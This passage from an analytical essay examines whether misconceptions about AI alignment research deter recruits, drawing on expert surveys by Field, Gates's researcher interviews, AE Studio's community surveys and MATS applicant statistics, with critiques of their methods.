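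California is easier to interpret because Senator Wiener, Lofgren, Pelosi and Newsom are all Democrats, so party differences can't explain the veto. Plenty of evidence shows that industry lobbied. Newsom's message, Lofgren's letters and the trade groups' letter never mention Yudkowsky or his proposals, though Lofgren and the trade groups did bring up existential risk. Records of who met the governor's staff that summer, and what they said about the bill's supporters, would be better evidence than anything published so far.

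## What the errors do to recruitment

Wrong ideas about alignment research could keep people out of it. A programmer who thinks the field is about robot uprisings may ignore its job adverts, and one who thinks its members are certain that everyone will die may see no point in joining them. The same ideas could also attract a narrow group who already hold the views wrongly attributed to the field. No study seems to have measured either effect directly. The nearest evidence is surveys of AI experts and alignment researchers, and figures on who applies for jobs and fellowships.

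### Unfamiliar terms and low concern

For a survey published in 2025, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Another 9%, or roughly ten people, were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study.

According to the abstract, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the results table has 77%). Not all of them were necessarily alarmed, since 43% of respondents agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures total about 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

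Field also asked how well people knew four terms from the alignment literature. One was scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people.

| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
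| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

The abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that figure counts only the people who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% had heard of it, because that many knew at least a little about it. Quoting the 21% figure as the abstract does makes AI experts look less informed than they are.

People who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to think the risks overstated, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Field overstates the link in the conclusion by calling it strong. The difference was more striking for scalable oversight, where 15% of people who knew the term agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly",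 compared with 41% of those who didn't.

People can also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. Just over half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, more than twice the share who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. A vocabulary test therefore partly measures whether someone reads the same papers and forums as alignment researchers.

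### Three explanations of the link

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, learning about it should raise concern, and the Harvard book talk provides some evidence that it does. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 15 people said they had known a little about the arguments beforehand. Nine of them gave a higher estimate of the risk after the talk, and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. But the study had no control group, the speaker was one of its two authors, and people who have just heard an hour of argument may feel some pressure to agree. Also, people who knew more about the arguments did not arrive significantly more worried than people who knew less, which fits badly with Field's suggestion.

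A second explanation is that worried people seek out the ideas. Safety researchers are the obvious example, and the more worried ESPAI respondents may have done the same.

The link between familiarity and concern could also come from the sample. Nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not reply. If well-informed sceptics were less likely to reply than well-informed worriers, familiarity and concern would go together among the respondents even if they didn't among experts in general. The few safety researchers may also have affected the results. Out of every 100 respondents, about 23 knew scalable oversight, and three or four of those thought we could always turn AI off. Suppose the 23 included all nine safety researchers and none of the nine thought so. Then about 25% of the other 14 thought so, and excluding the safety researchers shrinks the gap with people who didn't know the term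 from 26 percentage points to about 16.

A better study could separate these explanations. Researchers would draw a random sample of machine-learning authors, pay them enough that most replied, and test how well they understood the ideas instead of asking whether they knew the names. They would then teach a randomly chosen half about alignment for several hours and give the other half an equally long course on something else. They would measure everyone's concern before the courses, just after and a year later.

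If learning about alignment raises concern, concern should rise more in the half that studied it. If worried people seek out the ideas, those most concerned at the start should read more about alignment during the year, whichever course they took. If the link came from Field's sample, it should not appear in the first round of answers. All three explanations could be partly right. To study misconceptions in particular, the researchers could add a group that receives only corrections of common errors, and record who later applies for a job in the field.

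### What experts said about the arguments

Field ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings: Russell's 2014 comment on value alignment, an essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Participants found Russell's the most convincing. Their concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change could have been due to chance.

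Their comments help explain why. One participant wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to forecasts that extend a line on a graph, pointing out that by the same reasoning, transistors would eventually become smaller than the smallest meaningful length in physics. These people had read an argument and rejected part of it. A more accurate account of what alignment researchers believe might not have won them over.

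Field also asked respondents to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One chose the idea, familiar from films, that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans. Another chose the belief that people can turn AI off if it behaves badly, which 35% of the respondents held. A third thought people were wrong to expect a rogue AI, because the danger was slow damage to society through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. A recruiter who tries to correct misconceptions will therefore sometimes be arguing against experts' considered opinions.

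### What predicted an interest in alignment

A conversation may have more effect than a short passage. In February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates talked to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented the alignment problem and instrumental convergence, and asked whether the arguments seemed valid.

Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new at work. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) looked for anything that could have predicted these effects. The only useful predictor was whether people said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something. Neither agreeing with the arguments nor expecting AGI soon predicted a lasting effect, and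 none of the 13 people who had said they might work on long-term safety reported doing anything new.

Some factors did correlate with sympathy for the arguments at the time. People who thought AGI would never arrive were seldom concerned, and those who expected it sooner were more interested in alignment research. Researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more sympathetic, much as in Field's survey, and so were those at higher-ranked universities. Gates compared many pairs of variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these patterns may be due to chance. Gates also tended not to ask frustrated interviewees whether they had changed their minds, which inflates the share who said yes (41%).

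Most of the reasons people gave for not joining had little to do with misunderstanding. They wanted a specific technical problem close to their existing research, or felt that they had other priorities and that alignment was somebody else's job. A few did think "alignment" meant AI ethics, so they may have been turning down a different job from the one Gates had in mind. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) reports that when its author encouraged machine-learning experts to help specify what AI should do, the vast majority ignored or deflected the invitation. The paper suggests that machine learning appeals to people partly because it promises a career free of politics, and someone who wants such a career might stay away from alignment even if they understand it well.

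### A field's false picture of itself

Alignment researchers can also be wrong about their own colleagues. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports on about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who worked on other causes. Respondents rated statements, then predicted how their community as a whole would rate the same statements.

| Subject | What the alignment researchers thought | What they predicted their colleagues would think |
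|---|---|---|
| Whether making AI more capable conflicts with aligning it | Mostly that it doesn't | Mostly that it does |
| Whether AGI would arrive within five years | Mostly that it wouldn't | Mostly that it would |
| Whether the field should draw on more disciplines | More than 55% in favour | Lukewarm |
| Whether the field would make significant progress before AGI | Fairly hopeful | Less hopeful |

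Both groups also overestimated how highly their community valued intelligence. The effective altruists made the larger error, overestimating it by a factor of about 2.5, and they underestimated how much their community valued hard work, collaboration and people skills. The alignment researchers did, however, predict very accurately which lines of research their colleagues found most promising.

AE Studio recruited respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible person. One commenter had abandoned the survey because it was long and some questions seemed irrelevant, and guessed that the people who finished it would be junior, with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. In addition, 18% said they led or helped lead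 an alignment organisation. This is good evidence that the respondents weren't amateurs, but it doesn't show what people who didn't respond believed. AE Studio compared predictions about the whole community with respondents' own opinions. If many senior researchers who didn't respond thought that capability and alignment work conflict, the predictions may have been more accurate than they look. Two respondents also found the questions on this subject unclear.

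Newcomers can get a false picture of a field even when no one is careless, because a few people do much of the writing. In an invented example, a field has 100 researchers, and the ten most prolific write 70% of the posts. Eight of those ten think capability and alignment work conflict, as do 20 of the other 90. That is 28% of the researchers, but they write about 63% of the posts. A newcomer who learns about the field by reading will think most researchers hold this view.

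A false picture of the field could put people off. In *Is working on AI safety as dangerous as ignoring it?*, someone considering a career in the field describes hesitating because safety research might speed up AI. A person with that worry may be more reluctant to join if they think most alignment researchers share it, though the worry could be justified whatever most researchers think. Someone who works well with others but doesn't feel brilliant may not apply to a field that seems to prize brilliance above all. If the people who choose applicants share that impression, they may test for cleverness and pass over good collaborators, and the field would then come to resemble the false picture.

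Nobody has shown that these errors have narrowed the range of people who apply to work in alignment, and one set of figures suggests that new applicants were more varied in gender than existing researchers. In AE Studio's alignment sample, men outnumbered women by almost 9 to 1. According to a comment on the survey, the ratio among applicants to MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, was 4.6 to 1 for the winter of 2023–24 and 2.6 to 1 for the following summer.

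### Many applicants, too few supervisors

Attendees of the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security broadly agreed that AI safety is shorter of talent than of money. Fellowships nonetheless have far more applicants than places, so misconceptions don't seem to be keeping too many people away. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 2,203 people applied for its summer programme and 126 (5.7%) received offers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one this year.

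The field is mainly short of experienced people. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who reported plenty of talented juniors but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Organisations therefore prefer to hire people who need little help.

Misconceptions about the field probably do the most damage to recruitment when they mislead established machine-learning researchers, the kind of people Field and Gates questioned. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, so an error that puts off one experienced researcher who would have become a mentor could deprive the programme of roughly one place. Putting off applicants would probably do less harm. Suppose that wrong ideas had deterred one in ten of the people who would otherwise have applied to MATS. Without those ideas, about 2,450 people would have competed for the same 126 offers. The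 successful applicants might have been slightly better, but there would have been no more of them.

Experienced people from other professions are trying to move into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* is based on 2026 interviews with 18 of them and with seven people involved in hiring. The 18 had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, government and technology. They said they were worried about catastrophic risks, wanted to put their experience to use, or felt more responsible for the future since becoming parents. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs.

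These applicants' difficulties came after they had decided to join. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, yet some posts stayed empty for months. Five people involved in hiring described judging candidates' values partly by whether they had attended the community's events or knew its vocabulary. Some people in the field also had a misconception about outsiders. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety work, and replied that public-health staff constantly make decisions with too little information.

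These interviews and the figures on applicants can't show how many people misconceptions keep away, because they cover only people who tried to join. To find out, researchers would have to question people who had the right skills but never applied.

There is more evidence that the field is insular. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of research collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. The significance of that figure depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. If people chose partners at random, half of collaborations would stay within a group if the groups were equal in size, and 82% would if one group made up 90% of researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual world outside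 academia, and may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result. Insularity could come from misconceptions on either side, but also from different interests, funders and journals.

The most direct evidence of what outsiders think comes from a small, informal project. In May 2026 a former Google employee posted on LinkedIn, inviting people who had lost their jobs to consider AI safety. Within a day 27 people had booked calls, and about 11 of the calls had taken place when *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post* came out. The former employee had expected to advise people who already knew the field, but spent many of the calls explaining what it was. People who had worked in content moderation tended to assume that AI safety was the same kind of work, such as stopping users from abusing a product or stopping a model from producing forbidden material.

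They were partly right, but many of the organisations that are hiring worry about larger catastrophes. The misunderstanding had not stopped them from asking about the work, and by July about five people had applied through the post to BlueDot, which runs introductory courses. The organiser came to think that it is hard to convince people about catastrophic risk unless they already think like effective altruists, though becoming a parent or reading a book on the subject sometimes made people easier to convince. Eleven calls are too few to establish that, but recruiters who believe it will keep looking for effective altruists.
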